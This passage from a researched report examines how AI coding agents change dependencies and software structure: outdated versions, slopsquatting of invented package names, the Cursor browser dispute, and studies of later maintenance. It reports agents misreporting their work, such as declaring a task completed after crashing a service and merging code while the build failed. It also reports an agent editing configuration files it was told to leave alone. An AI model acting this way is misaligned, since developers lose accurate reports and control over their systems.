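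An added package can also install without trouble and then fail on the platform where the software runs. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, describe a user's September 2025 bug report about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent imported a file-storage library into a live service without checking that it worked on Cloudflare Workers, the platform hosting the service. The platform lacked a component that the library needed, so the service crashed and the user had to restore an earlier version. The agent had reported the work as completed. This is only the user's account, but the error message quoted in the bug report is consistent with it.

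### Changing a version

A version change is easy to overlook because the package's name stays the same. Neighbouring versions usually handle the few calls the tests make in the same way, and ordinary tests don't check for known security holes in an old release. A newer release can also cause trouble, for instance by dropping support for the clinic's server.

Agents often write version numbers from memory, and these may be out of date. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 short programming requests that never mentioned packages and ran each request three times. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated package version in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

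Those rates varied widely by package ecosystem. Both agents declared outdated versions in all 30 of their runs with GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, where no install command looks up the latest release. Without those runs, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared an outdated version in any Python or npm run, mostly because they used commands that fetch the latest release. For Java packages, Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and declared an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek checked it in only 14 and declared an outdated version in 19.

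Both agents deliberately chose an old release of one package because later releases needed a newer version of the Go programming language than the machine had. Sharma and colleagues still count any version that rules out the latest release as outdated, and their tool, also called YUL, blocks the edit until the agent corrects it. With the tool running, 39 of 42 outdated Opus runs and 52 of 54 outdated DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release. This helps a developer who wants the latest release, but if the clinic had stayed on an older version on purpose, the tool would push the agent to depart from the intended design.

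### How an invented name becomes an attack

When a coding agent names a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But the faulty import can remain in a part of a Python program that no test runs, because Python looks for a package only when it reaches the line that imports it.

The greater danger comes when somebody registers the name. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, from "slop", slang for poor AI output, and the older practice of squatting on a name. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sets out the attack in steps, which come down to these:

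1. An attacker asks AI models for code and notes which of the packages they name don't exist.
2. The attacker registers a malicious package under one of those names.
3. Later, a developer asks the same model, or a related one, for similar code, and it produces the same name.
4. The package manager finds the name in the registry and installs the attacker's package.
5. The malicious code runs on the developer's machine.

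Installation succeeds because a package manager fetches whatever the registry holds under the requested name. According to Churilov, neither npm's registry nor PyPI, the main Python registry, reviews first-time uploads. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, warn that a package's presence in a registry is therefore no evidence that it is safe. They cite an earlier test in which a researcher published a package under an invented name, and other people downloaded it and used it in their own code.

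If the malicious package provides the functions that the agent's code calls, the build and tests also pass. A failed installation therefore warns the developer only while nobody has registered the name. Before installing an unfamiliar package, a developer should check who publishes it and how long it has existed, because its existence alone doesn't show that it is safe. Age matters because a model can't have learned about a package that appeared after its training data ended. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts such a package as invented even though it now exists.

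### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, which led to 2.23 million package recommendations. Of these, 19.7% were for nonexistent packages, with 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open-source ones.

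An invented library name is more useful to an attacker if models produce it repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten answers for 43% of the prompts and never reappeared for 39%. These results are dated, since the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and CodeLlama.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model named didn't exist, and DeepSeek, the only open model, had a rate similar to the others. These rates are close to the best results from 2024, but the comparison is only approximate. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking each model to list what its code needed, while Churilov took them from install commands and import statements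 in the answers. The prompts had also been public for more than a year, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

The five models had 104 invented names in common, and 54 of those differed by one character from a real package's name. An attacker who registered a shared name could reach users of several companies' models at once. Such attacks seem rare so far. Of the 2,282 different names that the models in Churilov's study invented, 25 (about 1%) had an owner six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware that the registries had since removed.

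Part of Churilov's list was public during those six months by mistake, and the published names didn't attract more registrations than the rest. That is only mildly reassuring, because the groups were too small for the study to detect anything less than a rise from about 1% to 10.5%.

Small models invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which gives a model relevant documents to consult, reduced this to 11.5%. But Sharma and colleagues note that retrieval reduced invention in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and programming language they tested.

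Unlike these models, a coding agent can query the registry or see an installation fail. Churilov didn't test such agents but suggests that retrieval could eliminate invented names. In one trial, Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a particular nonexistent package without looking it up. It did so, and YUL blocked the edit. Because the researchers supplied the name, the trial doesn't show how often an agent would invent one by itself. Registry access should make invented names rarer, but it can't protect an agent from a name that an attacker has already registered, because the lookup will succeed.

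### The libraries that models reach for

If a request doesn't name a library, the model may choose one out of habit. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an outside library without saying which. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, and every model used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most. NumPy, which handles numerical arrays, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

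Some of this comes from the set-up, since a model that has to use an outside library will pick one even if it needs none. However, Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they reworded the instruction in a smaller trial. A reference solution is only one way to do a task, so using NumPy isn't necessarily wrong. When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best libraries for a project, the rankings only weakly matched the libraries they used in their code. A developer who asks an agent which library is best therefore shouldn't assume that the agent will use it.

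The models in that experiment, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and they had no project to look at. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests from agents on GitHub and found imports of 3,988 different outside packages. They suggest that seeing a whole project leads agents to use a wider range of libraries. This is plausible because an agent can see what the project already uses, but the pull requests came from five agents working in four languages and 1,832 projects, so we would expect more variety anyway than in one model's answers to 525 Python tasks.

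### Dependency changes by agents and by people

Twist and Zhang found that agents added packages in only 1.3% of the pull requests, and many of those packages were testing tools. The agents stated a version for 75% of the packages they added.

Singla and colleagues compared agents with people, using a larger part of the same collection. For each package that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a security vulnerability that was already public.

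| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes of any kind | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Added or updated packages with a known security hole | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Of these, packages with a safe version available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of these, packages that needed a major upgrade to become safe | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Holes fixed minus holes introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

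Agents chose a package version with a known vulnerability about one and a half times as often as people did. Their choices were also harder to fix, because the fix could require a major upgrade, which may break code that uses the package. Many of these choices were avoidable, since a safe version usually existed.

The last row is weaker evidence against agents than it looks. People averaged nearly ten dependency changes per pull request and agents fewer than two, so the two groups were probably doing different work. Updating a project's packages fixes many old vulnerabilities, and developers may seldom have given agents that job. Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether the tasks were comparable, and present the human figures as context.

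The count also depends heavily on the method. Singla and colleagues classify 45% of the agents' changes, or about 24,000, as additions, while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Twist and Zhang left out some languages, but about four fifths of the agents' pull requests were in both studies, so the languages probably don't explain the whole difference. Neither team knew what the developers had asked for, so a package that looks unrequested may have been in the instructions. The figures therefore describe how agents handle dependencies but don't measure how often they depart from a design.

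### Cursor's browser "from scratch"

In January 2026, a public dispute broke out over a web browser that AI agents had supposedly built from scratch. On 14 January, Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, published a post about running large numbers of agents on one project. According to *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), Cursor had given the agents the goal of "building a web browser from scratch". They worked for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code.

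Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, went further on social media. He wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). A Hacker News commenter, nindalf, quotes him as describing a from-scratch rendering engine (the part that turns a web page's code into a picture) with components including HTML parsing and a custom JavaScript virtual machine, which runs a page's scripts.

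The commenter then opened the project's dependency file and found three existing packages:

- html5ever, which reads HTML, the language that describes a page's content
- cssparser, which reads CSS, the language that describes its appearance
- rquickjs, which lets a program run JavaScript using an existing engine called QuickJS

The first two packages come from Servo, an open-source browser engine that Mozilla started. The third isn't part of Servo. nindalf went too far in concluding that the agents' browser was just Servo with extra steps, because the two Servo packages read HTML and CSS but don't lay out the page or draw it. Still, html5ever is hard to reconcile with a claim to have written the HTML parsing from scratch, and rquickjs is a good reason to doubt the custom virtual machine. The dependency file doesn't prove that the virtual machine claim is false, though, because it doesn't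 show how much of rquickjs the program uses.

A separate complaint was that the browser didn't compile. embedding-shapes tried to compile it on 16 January and got 34 errors. He found no commit among the last 100 that compiled cleanly, and reported that recent pull requests had been merged while the automatic checks were failing. At the end of each cycle of the agents' work, another agent had judged whether the project was complete (Willison, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026), but that evidently didn't keep the build working.

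Red Hot Cyber reports that other developers later compiled the code, some after fixing errors and others after reading the build instructions. Willison also ran the browser. His notes, copied in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), describe a Google home page that looked mostly correct, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them.

Cursor replied that the browser was an experiment. Wilson Lin, the engineer responsible, told Willison (2026) in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that he had never meant it to be production software. *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes a browser engineer, Oliver Medhurst, who thought it fair to call the project a demonstration but also called the code "incredibly bloated". This reasonably answers complaints about unfinished features, but it doesn't explain what "from scratch" meant.

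The phrase has at least three readings. It could mean starting from an empty repository, which would allow all three packages, writing the browser's own components, which would rule them out, or using no outside code at all. Truell's list of components points to the second reading. So does the purpose of the experiment, which was to see how far agents could get with work that takes human teams months, because each component that people had already written left less for the agents to demonstrate. But a human team might well have used html5ever too.

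The strictest reading of "from scratch" is hard to meet even when a developer tries. embedding-shapes later built his own browser in three days with a single Codex agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it had 20,000 lines of Rust and no outside Rust packages, but still relied on the operating system to draw text and images. For his C compiler, Carlini asked for no dependencies, which is much less open to argument than "from scratch".

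Anyone could settle the dispute over the build by compiling the code. Settling the dispute over borrowed code required reading the dependency file, because a browser can show the same page whether its HTML parser is new or borrowed. But the file doesn't prove that the agents departed from their instructions. If Cursor's prompts allowed outside packages, the agents did as they were told, and the fault lay in the announcement.

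### When a library is better than the agent's own code

Avoiding a new package can be worse than adding one. Suppose the payment provider notifies the clinic's server of each refund in a message with a digital signature that proves who sent it. An agent that strictly follows the ban on new packages might write the cryptographic check itself and test it with one genuine signature and one obvious fake. Both tests could pass even though the check would accept a more careful forgery.

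Singla and colleagues include a task like this in their plan for a benchmark. A solution that uses an approved cryptography library passes, and one that implements its own cryptography fails as unsafe, even if it passes the ordinary tests. People have spent years looking for mistakes in widely used libraries, and when somebody finds one, the library's maintainers can issue a fix. The agent's version has no maintainer except the clinic's developer, who may not know it exists. Time zone code needs maintainers too, because governments sometimes change their clocks.

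This is a good reason to ask the developer to relax the rule. It doesn't justify adding the library silently, because the developer would still believe the service had no new packages and wouldn't watch for the library's security fixes. Asking may also lead to a better solution, such as using a cryptography library already in the project.

### What disclosure and the lock file settle

Most package managers can keep a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in a project, including the packages that other packages need. By comparing the lock file before and after the agent's work, a developer can find most dependency changes without running anything:

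| Change | What the comparison shows | What the developer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Named library replaced | One name gone and another in its place | Why, and whether the licence and support are acceptable |
| Package added | A new entry, plus one for each package it needs | Whether the project needed it |
| Version changed | The old and new version numbers | Whether the new version is safe and suits the clinic's server |
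| Invented package that someone has registered | A new entry like any other | Who published it and what it does |

The agent's report can fill in part of the last column. A statement such as "I replaced the messaging library because it doesn't support the server's version of Python" gives the developer a claim to check and a decision to make. If the agent reports "no new packages", the developer can check that against the lock file in a minute, and an automatic rule about allowed packages can do the same on every change.

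But lock files are long, and adding one package can add dozens of entries. Twist and Zhang left them out of their study because so many entries are for packages that the project's own code never uses directly. Lock files also miss some changes, such as when an agent copies a library's source code into the project, or writes its own replacement for a library and removes the original. They don't include the versions used in GitHub Actions either, which are in separate workflow files.

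Many lock files also store a checksum for each package, a short code calculated from its contents, so that later installations fetch the same file. This protects the clinic if somebody tampers with a good package afterwards. But if the first installation fetched a slopsquatter's package, the stored checksum matches that package, and every colleague will install it too.

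## Changes to layers, data models and shared code

The clinic's developer could find a new package in the lock file, but no equivalent file lists changes to the service's structure. An agent can duplicate a rule instead of calling the code that already applies it. It can make one part of the program call another that the design forbids it to call, or store data in a different shape from the one the developer intended. In all three cases, the service may work correctly when delivered. The problems appear later, perhaps after months, when somebody else is changing the code for another task.

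### One availability rule, written twice

The clinic's booking layer has a function that decides whether a vet is free:

```python
def is_free(vet, start, end):
    return not any(b.start < end and start < b.end
                   for b in bookings_for(vet))
```

A few weeks after the service opens, the developer asks an agent to add a separate page for booking video consultations. The agent could call `is_free`, but it writes its own version:

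```python
def can_book_video(vet, start, end):
    for booking in bookings_for(vet):
        if start < booking.end and end > booking.start:
            return False
    return True
```

Both functions reject any appointment that overlaps an existing one, so they return the same result for every vet and time. Testing those results can't reveal that the code now implements the rule twice, just as testing responses couldn't distinguish the two versions of the upcoming-appointments endpoint. The new function also follows the layering rules, because it gets the bookings from the permitted layer.

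Then the vets complain that they have no time to write up their notes, and the clinic decides to leave ten minutes between appointments. The developer changes `is_free`:

```python
GAP = timedelta(minutes=10)

def is_free(vet, start, end):
    return not any(b.start < end + GAP and start < b.end + GAP
                   for b in bookings_for(vet))
```

If a vet has a visit from 10:00 to 10:20, the main booking page now offers 10:30 at the earliest, but the video page still offers 10:20. The developer's new test of the gap passes because it calls `is_free`. The old tests of the video page also pass, and one of them may require the 10:20 slot to be available. The clinic discovers the problem when a vet is late for a video call.

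A search for `is_free` won't find the second copy, and a tool that looks for copied lines probably won't either, because the agent wrote the same rule in different code. The developer has to suspect that another copy exists and look for code that compares appointment times.

Similar code isn't always a departure from the design, though. The clinic might stop taking bookings an hour before a visit and also open the video waiting room an hour before it. Two functions would then subtract an hour from the start time, but merging them would be a mistake because the clinic might want to change only one of the periods. Availability is different because the developer wants a single rule for all of a vet's appointments.

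Reusing shared code also carries a risk. If video visits needed slightly different treatment, the agent might edit `is_free` to suit them and so change every other page that calls it. Developers sometimes try to prevent this by telling the agent to leave existing code alone. In one case that Al Hasan and Biswas cite, an agent with that instruction changed core configuration files anyway, and the system failed to boot. An agent that did obey would have a reason to write a second copy whenever the existing function didn't quite fit. "Reuse the availability function, and ask before changing it" would be a better instruction at the clinic.

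### Calls that skip a layer or go the wrong way

The page that still listed a dead cat's check-up skipped the booking layer, so it missed a rule added there later. Sometimes the omission is harder to notice. If the developer changes that layer to log which staff open a pet's medical notes, a page that bypasses it will show the same notes without logging who opened them. When an owner complains that somebody looked at their pet's file without good reason, nobody will know that the log is incomplete.

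Layering rules usually also say which way calls may go. At the clinic, web pages may use the booking layer, but the booking layer may not use the web pages. An agent working on the booking layer might need to print a date, find a suitable function among the web pages and import it. The website runs as before, and the tests pass on the developer's computer, where everything is installed. But the program that sends reminders also uses the booking layer, and it runs at night on a small server of its own. It now has to load the web pages too, along with settings and packages that the small server doesn't have.

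Either kind of call is usually easy to fix while there is only one. The developer moves the date function to a place both parts may use, or replaces the direct query with a call to the layer. After twenty such calls, the layer no longer protects anything, because a developer who wants to rename a database column has to read the whole program to find what depends on it. An automatic check of imports can catch many of these calls on the day an agent writes them, but it is much less help with duplicated rules.

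### A data model with the wrong shape

A data model sets out what a system records, which fields each record has and how the records relate. In the clinic's design, each booking stores the pet's record number. Suppose the agent building the booking form stores the pet's name as text instead. The calendar still shows the right name, the tests, which check for that name, pass, and the demonstration works.

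Six months later, the vet asks for a page that lists each pet's past visits. This would take one short query with the intended model, but with the agent's model the developer has to match names. "Milo" and "milo" are easy to match, but one owner gave a new kitten the name of the cat that had died, and another typed "both cats" into the box. The bookings don't record which animal came in, so somebody has to go through the vets' notes or phone the owners.

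This makes a reshaped data model harder to undo than the other two departures. Once the developer finds the second availability rule, deleting it takes a few minutes. But every day of use adds more bookings in the wrong shape, and no change to the code can recover a fact that the service never stored. Other things come to depend on the shape, such as the spreadsheet that the clinic's accountant fills from the bookings table. Converting the stored records is also risky, because a mistake can damage correct data.

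An agent can do similar harm by tidying. The clinic's service copies the price of a consultation into each booking, although the price list already has it. The copy looks like needless duplication to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. If an agent replaced it with a link to the price list, the totals would match in every test until the clinic raised its prices, and then old invoices would change. Perhaps nobody wrote down why the copy is there. Naur thought programmers carry this sort of knowledge in their heads.

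Changes to the data model are relatively easy to see because the table definitions are short compared with the rest of the code, and most projects keep them in one place. A developer who has time to read only one part of an agent's work would often do best to read the table definitions.

### How small risks add up

Any one of these departures may be rare. But if each change has probability *p* of introducing one, and the changes are independent of each other, the probability of at least one departure in *n* changes is:

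*P(at least one departure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each change has a 2% risk of departing from the intended design, the chance of at least one departure in 50 changes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Over 100 changes it is about 87%. To keep the chance below 10% over 50 changes, the risk per change would have to be about 0.2%. If a reviewer caught half of the departures before they were merged, the risk per change would fall to 1%, and the chance of at least one in 50 changes would fall to just under 40%.

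The 2% is invented, and the assumption of independence is probably wrong. Departures may cluster, because the same agent reads the same context file each time. Suppose that in nine projects out of ten the context file describes the layers clearly and there are no departures, while in the tenth the file omits the layers and each change has a 20% risk of a departure. The average risk is still 2%, but after 50 changes only about 10% of projects would contain a departure, and each of those would contain about ten. A developer on one of those projects would do better to correct the context file than to inspect every change more closely.

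The risk can also rise as a project goes on, because agents pick up conventions from its existing code. Ghimire and Damian counted 107 imports that broke a written rule in one project, and a new agent working there could copy them. If agents copy earlier departures, the changes are not independent, and applying the first change's 2% risk to all fifty would underestimate the number of departures.

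### When the request specifies the structure

An agent can't be expected to follow a design it doesn't know, so an obvious remedy is to describe the structure in the request. *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) tested how well agents handle such requests. Each of its 80 tasks asked for a complete server for a blogging site with articles, comments and user profiles. Every request included the same API contract of about 500 lines, which lists the server's 19 endpoints and specifies what each one must accept and return. The server's required behaviour was therefore always the same, and only the requirements for how to build it varied.

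Every request named one of eight web frameworks, which are packages that handle the routine work of a website. Beyond that, a request could impose up to three structural requirements:

- an architecture of four layers, each in its own directory, in which a layer may depend only on the one below it
- a particular database, either PostgreSQL or the simpler SQLite
- a particular object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program handle database rows as if they were ordinary objects

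Level L0 imposed none of these requirements, L1 imposed one, L2 two and L3 all three. To score a server, the researchers sent it 32 requests in a fixed order and checked its responses with 291 assertions. They also ran up to three structural checks, called verifiers, on the agent's code. If the code failed any verifier, the whole run scored zero.

The table shows the average percentage of assertions passed by two models, both run through the OpenHands agent program. MiniMax-M2.5 attempted 16 of the 80 tasks, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted all of them.

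| Level | Structural requirements | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 95.6% | 73.0% |
| L1 | One | 97.0% | 51.7% |
| L2 | Two | 87.3% | 42.7% |
| L3 | Three | 78.6% | 27.6% |

The more capable combinations of model and agent program scored about 30 points lower on average at L3 than at L0. Dente and colleagues kept this figure in their abstract for an October 2026 conference. The average run at L3 also used about three times as much input text as the average run at L0.

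Almost all of the lost points came from failures that the ordinary tests detected. The average fall was still 28 points when the researchers counted only the assertions. Among runs that had structural requirements and passed the tests, at most 0.7% failed a verifier. Judging by the verifiers, the agents mostly built the structure they were asked for but got the behaviour wrong. Of 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next that were examined more closely, about 71% involved a server that started properly but returned wrong answers, often because of a faulty database query, and only 1% were classed as constraint violations.

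This is good evidence that structural requirements make it harder for agents to produce working software. It gives little support to the claim that agents which pass the tests often break the structure. However, 0.7% isn't a reliable estimate of how often they do, because the verifiers are lenient. The architecture verifier checks for at least three of the four layers and for upward imports, such as database code importing from the web pages. A web page that skips the middle layer and imports the database code directly would therefore pass, although the request forbids it. This is the departure that worries the clinic's developer. The ORM verifier only checks for signs that the code includes the right library. Dente and colleagues acknowledge that a program could import the library and then send its own queries to the database.

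There were also few fully successful runs to inspect. At L3, the best combination passed all 291 assertions in only 8.3% of its runs. An agent that routinely passes every test might break the structure more or less often than these agents did.

Requiring a particular database lowered scores the most. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in one requirement and found that requiring PostgreSQL lowered the score by 19.3 points on average, and SQLite by 14.3. Requiring the layered architecture lowered it by 9.1 points, and naming an ORM by less than 2. Some of the database effect probably comes from added work rather than disobedience, because an agent can choose whichever database it finds easiest when the request names none. The architecture figure better isolates the effect of a purely structural requirement, and it is less than a third of the headline 30-point drop.

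To check that the difficulty wasn't limited to new software, the researchers removed features from existing servers that had layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM, then asked agents to put them back. GPT-5.2 with OpenHands did best, completing 55% of the 20 tasks. Agents struggled here too, but Dente and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the structure from other possible causes. The strongest models in the study are several releases old, and newer ones may lose fewer points.

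For the clinic's developer, the results suggest stating the structural requirements that matter and leaving out the rest, even if the agent then fails more tests. The developer can see a failed test, but if the request never mentions the booking layer, the agent may return a server that passes more tests and ignores the layer, with no visible sign of a problem.

### Complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

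A program can also become harder to change even when its code breaks no rules. When the clinic wants cancelled video visits treated differently from cancelled clinic visits, the quickest solution is to add another `if` to the function that handles cancellations. The same goes for visits the clinic cancels, visits cancelled within 24 hours and visits paid for by an insurer. Each change is small and passes its tests, but the function ends up with so many special cases that nobody can safely add another.

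Programmers often measure how complicated code is by its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. For a simple function, this equals the number of decisions plus one. Suppose a service's cancellation function starts with three decisions, giving it a complexity of 4. After a year of additions, it might have 24 decisions and a complexity of 25. If the service's other functions have a combined complexity of 60 throughout, the total rises from 64 to 85, or by about a third. But the cancellation function's share rises from 6% to 29%, so looking only at the total would understate the problem. A developer who had split the work among several small functions could have added the same 21 decisions and left each function easy to read.

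*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) measured how open-source projects changed after they began using Cursor. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in adopting projects with the change expected without adoption, estimated from other projects or earlier periods. On average, adoption raised lines added by 28.6%, but the gain was statistically significant only in the first two months. Warnings from tools that check code for likely faults rose by 30.3% and code complexity rose by 41.6%, and these increases lasted.

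The lasting rise in complexity is concerning, particularly because the extra output soon faded, but it doesn't measure departures from a design. More code generally contains more decisions, whoever writes it, so some of the rise may reflect larger programs. The maintainers may also have knowingly accepted the extra complexity. Cursor users in 2025 could take suggestions line by line as well as hand over whole tasks, so the results don't isolate the work of agents.

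The same study found no significant effect on the density of duplicate lines, which is evidence against the fear that AI tools fill projects with copied code. The result is less reassuring about rules like the clinic's, because a count of duplicate lines would not include `can_book_video`, which repeats the rule in different code.

### Whether later work suffers

A sceptic might reply that a program's structure doesn't matter in itself, because users never see its layers and a developer who delegates most changes to agents may seldom read the code. On this view, structure is worth protecting only if later work goes worse without it, so we should measure that work directly instead of counting decisions and imports.

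In 2026, two research teams tried to test whether code written by an agent is a worse foundation for later work than code written by people. Both gave an agent the same task twice, once on top of each kind of code. If the agent-written code is a worse foundation, the agent should fail more often when building on it.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a set of 100 sequences of three changes taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. In one run, an agent makes all three changes, building each on its own earlier ones. In a parallel run, it makes the second and third changes on top of the original developers' code. Five agent systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs, each consisting of the same change made on the agent's code and on the developers' code.

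Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when building on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap widened to 14 points when success also required passing the tests of earlier tasks in the sequence. Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's code already failed any of those earlier tests before the new task began:

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | Full success from developers' code | Full success from agent's code |
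|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9% figure is partly a matter of definition, since an agent that starts with a failing test must repair it without being asked to count as fully successful. But on those 1,349 pairs, agents also solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own code. When their code passed all the earlier tests, this disadvantage disappeared. After removing tasks that an earlier change had already solved or that the researchers couldn't check, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

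Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind consists mainly of failing tests, and that code which passes is as good a foundation as the developers' own. Most of the inherited failures come from tasks that the agent failed at the time, rather than from working features that broke later. On average, agents passed the first task's tests in only about 43% of sequences. The agents also couldn't see any of these tests, whereas in a normal project an agent or a developer could run the earlier tests after each change and fix any failures.

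One inherited failure began when an agent had to add a function that accepts the text of a code change as a string. Its version split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to make a related function accept strings as well, and the agent read its earlier code and copied the faulty approach. The same agent used the correct approach and passed when it started that task from the developers' version.

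One case in the study fits its main conclusion less well. An agent had to make a program that reads schedules of automatic jobs work under Python 3, which lacks Python 2's `xrange` function. The original developer defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Code added later from the project's history relied on the shared definition, which the agent's version lacked, and 8 of 10 tests for the third task failed in code unrelated to that task. The earlier tests had not revealed that the agent fixed a file-wide problem in only a few places.

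Other evidence suggests that this isn't an isolated case. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a method they call CodeThread. They took problems from four existing benchmarks and deleted the code inside the functions that would need to change to solve each problem. An agent rewrote those functions from a description, and the researchers kept only the rewrites that passed all the tests of existing behaviour. They then had the agent attempt the original problem twice, once on its own rewrite and once on the human code.

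Although the rewritten code had passed its tests, agents usually did worse on it than on the human code. Across four models and four benchmarks, success was lower on the agent's code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 13.1 points. The other four showed no difference or a gain, including one based on only 16 shared problems. The average loss was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour). In 454 cases, agents succeeded on only one of the two versions, and 64.3% of those successes were on the human code.

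Patel and colleagues found that cyclomatic complexity and similar measures of the rewritten code explained almost none of the difference. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, for example by returning an empty value where the human code would have stopped with an error. If it had, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). These changes alter behaviour in situations that the existing tests didn't cover. Even so, most of the difference remained unexplained, and an AI judge could trace the failing test to such a change in only about a fifth of the failures it examined.

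The two studies therefore disagree about code that passes its earlier tests. Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage, while Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage of several points. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. In CodeThread, the follow-up problem always concerns the functions that the agent has just rewritten, whereas in SWE-Maintain about 39% of later tasks touch no file that a developer's earlier change had touched. CodeThread also used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and covered ten programming languages instead of one.

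CodeThread's method may also exaggerate the disadvantage. The human code in each problem contains the fault that the agent must later fix. The researchers had to discard any agent rewrite that avoided the fault, because no follow-up task remained, and this removed some of the agents' best work. The models may also have seen the published solutions during training, as OpenAI found with some models and SWE-bench Verified. A memorized solution fits the human code it was written for better than it fits a rewrite. Pan and colleagues also used old project histories, but they argue that any advantage from memorization should also have appeared among the pairs that passed the earlier tests, and it didn't.

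Failing tests seem to hinder later agents much more than poor structure does, at least over two or three changes. Complexity scores are a poor basis for conclusions about structure, since neither study found that they predict when later work will fail. SWE-Maintain's null result is weak evidence, because only 36 pairs in that part of the analysis had an agent failing on its own code and succeeding on the developers', so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

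Pan and colleagues go further and tell practitioners that protecting later maintenance depends on keeping the tests passing, not on reviewing agents' code for structural drift, but their evidence is too limited to support that advice. In SWE-Maintain, half of the changes took developers 17 lines or fewer, and half of the projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines, so agents had little room to build a parallel system or cross a layer boundary. The sequences stop at three changes, and the gap was larger at the third than at the second. Agents also did all the later work, so the results don't show how well a human developer could work with the same code.

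The tasks also rarely create the conditions in which the departures in the clinic's software would cause problems. A duplicated rule causes trouble when somebody changes it, but only 14 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain modify behaviour that an earlier task introduced. Far more extend such behaviour, which an agent can do without finding the second copy of a rule. The experiments carry forward a project's code but no customer records, so an agent that stored pets' names as text would never have to work out which of several pets called Milo came in on 3 March.

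## How often work that passes tests breaks the design

To measure how often passing tests hide a departure from the design, researchers have to judge the same work against both the tests and the design. They have done this with patches, or sets of changes to existing software. One team checked patches against rules taken from each project's code reviews. Another asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, whether they would merge patches that had passed the tests.

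### Mining design rules from code reviews

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, built SWE-Shield, a benchmark that adds design rules to problems from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Projects rarely write such rules down, but reviewers often state them when they comment on a pull request. The team used language models to collect them:

1. A model reads each review discussion six comments at a time and picks out design suggestions, along with the reasons given for them.
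2. A program compares the code before and after the discussion, and a model judges whether the programmer adopted the suggestion.
3. The program groups similar suggestions, and a model merges them into rules. Each rule describes a design problem, one or more acceptable solutions and the conditions under which each solution applies.
4. The program links a rule to a benchmark problem if the rule came from the review of the pull request that originally solved it, or if it resembles the changes in that pull request.

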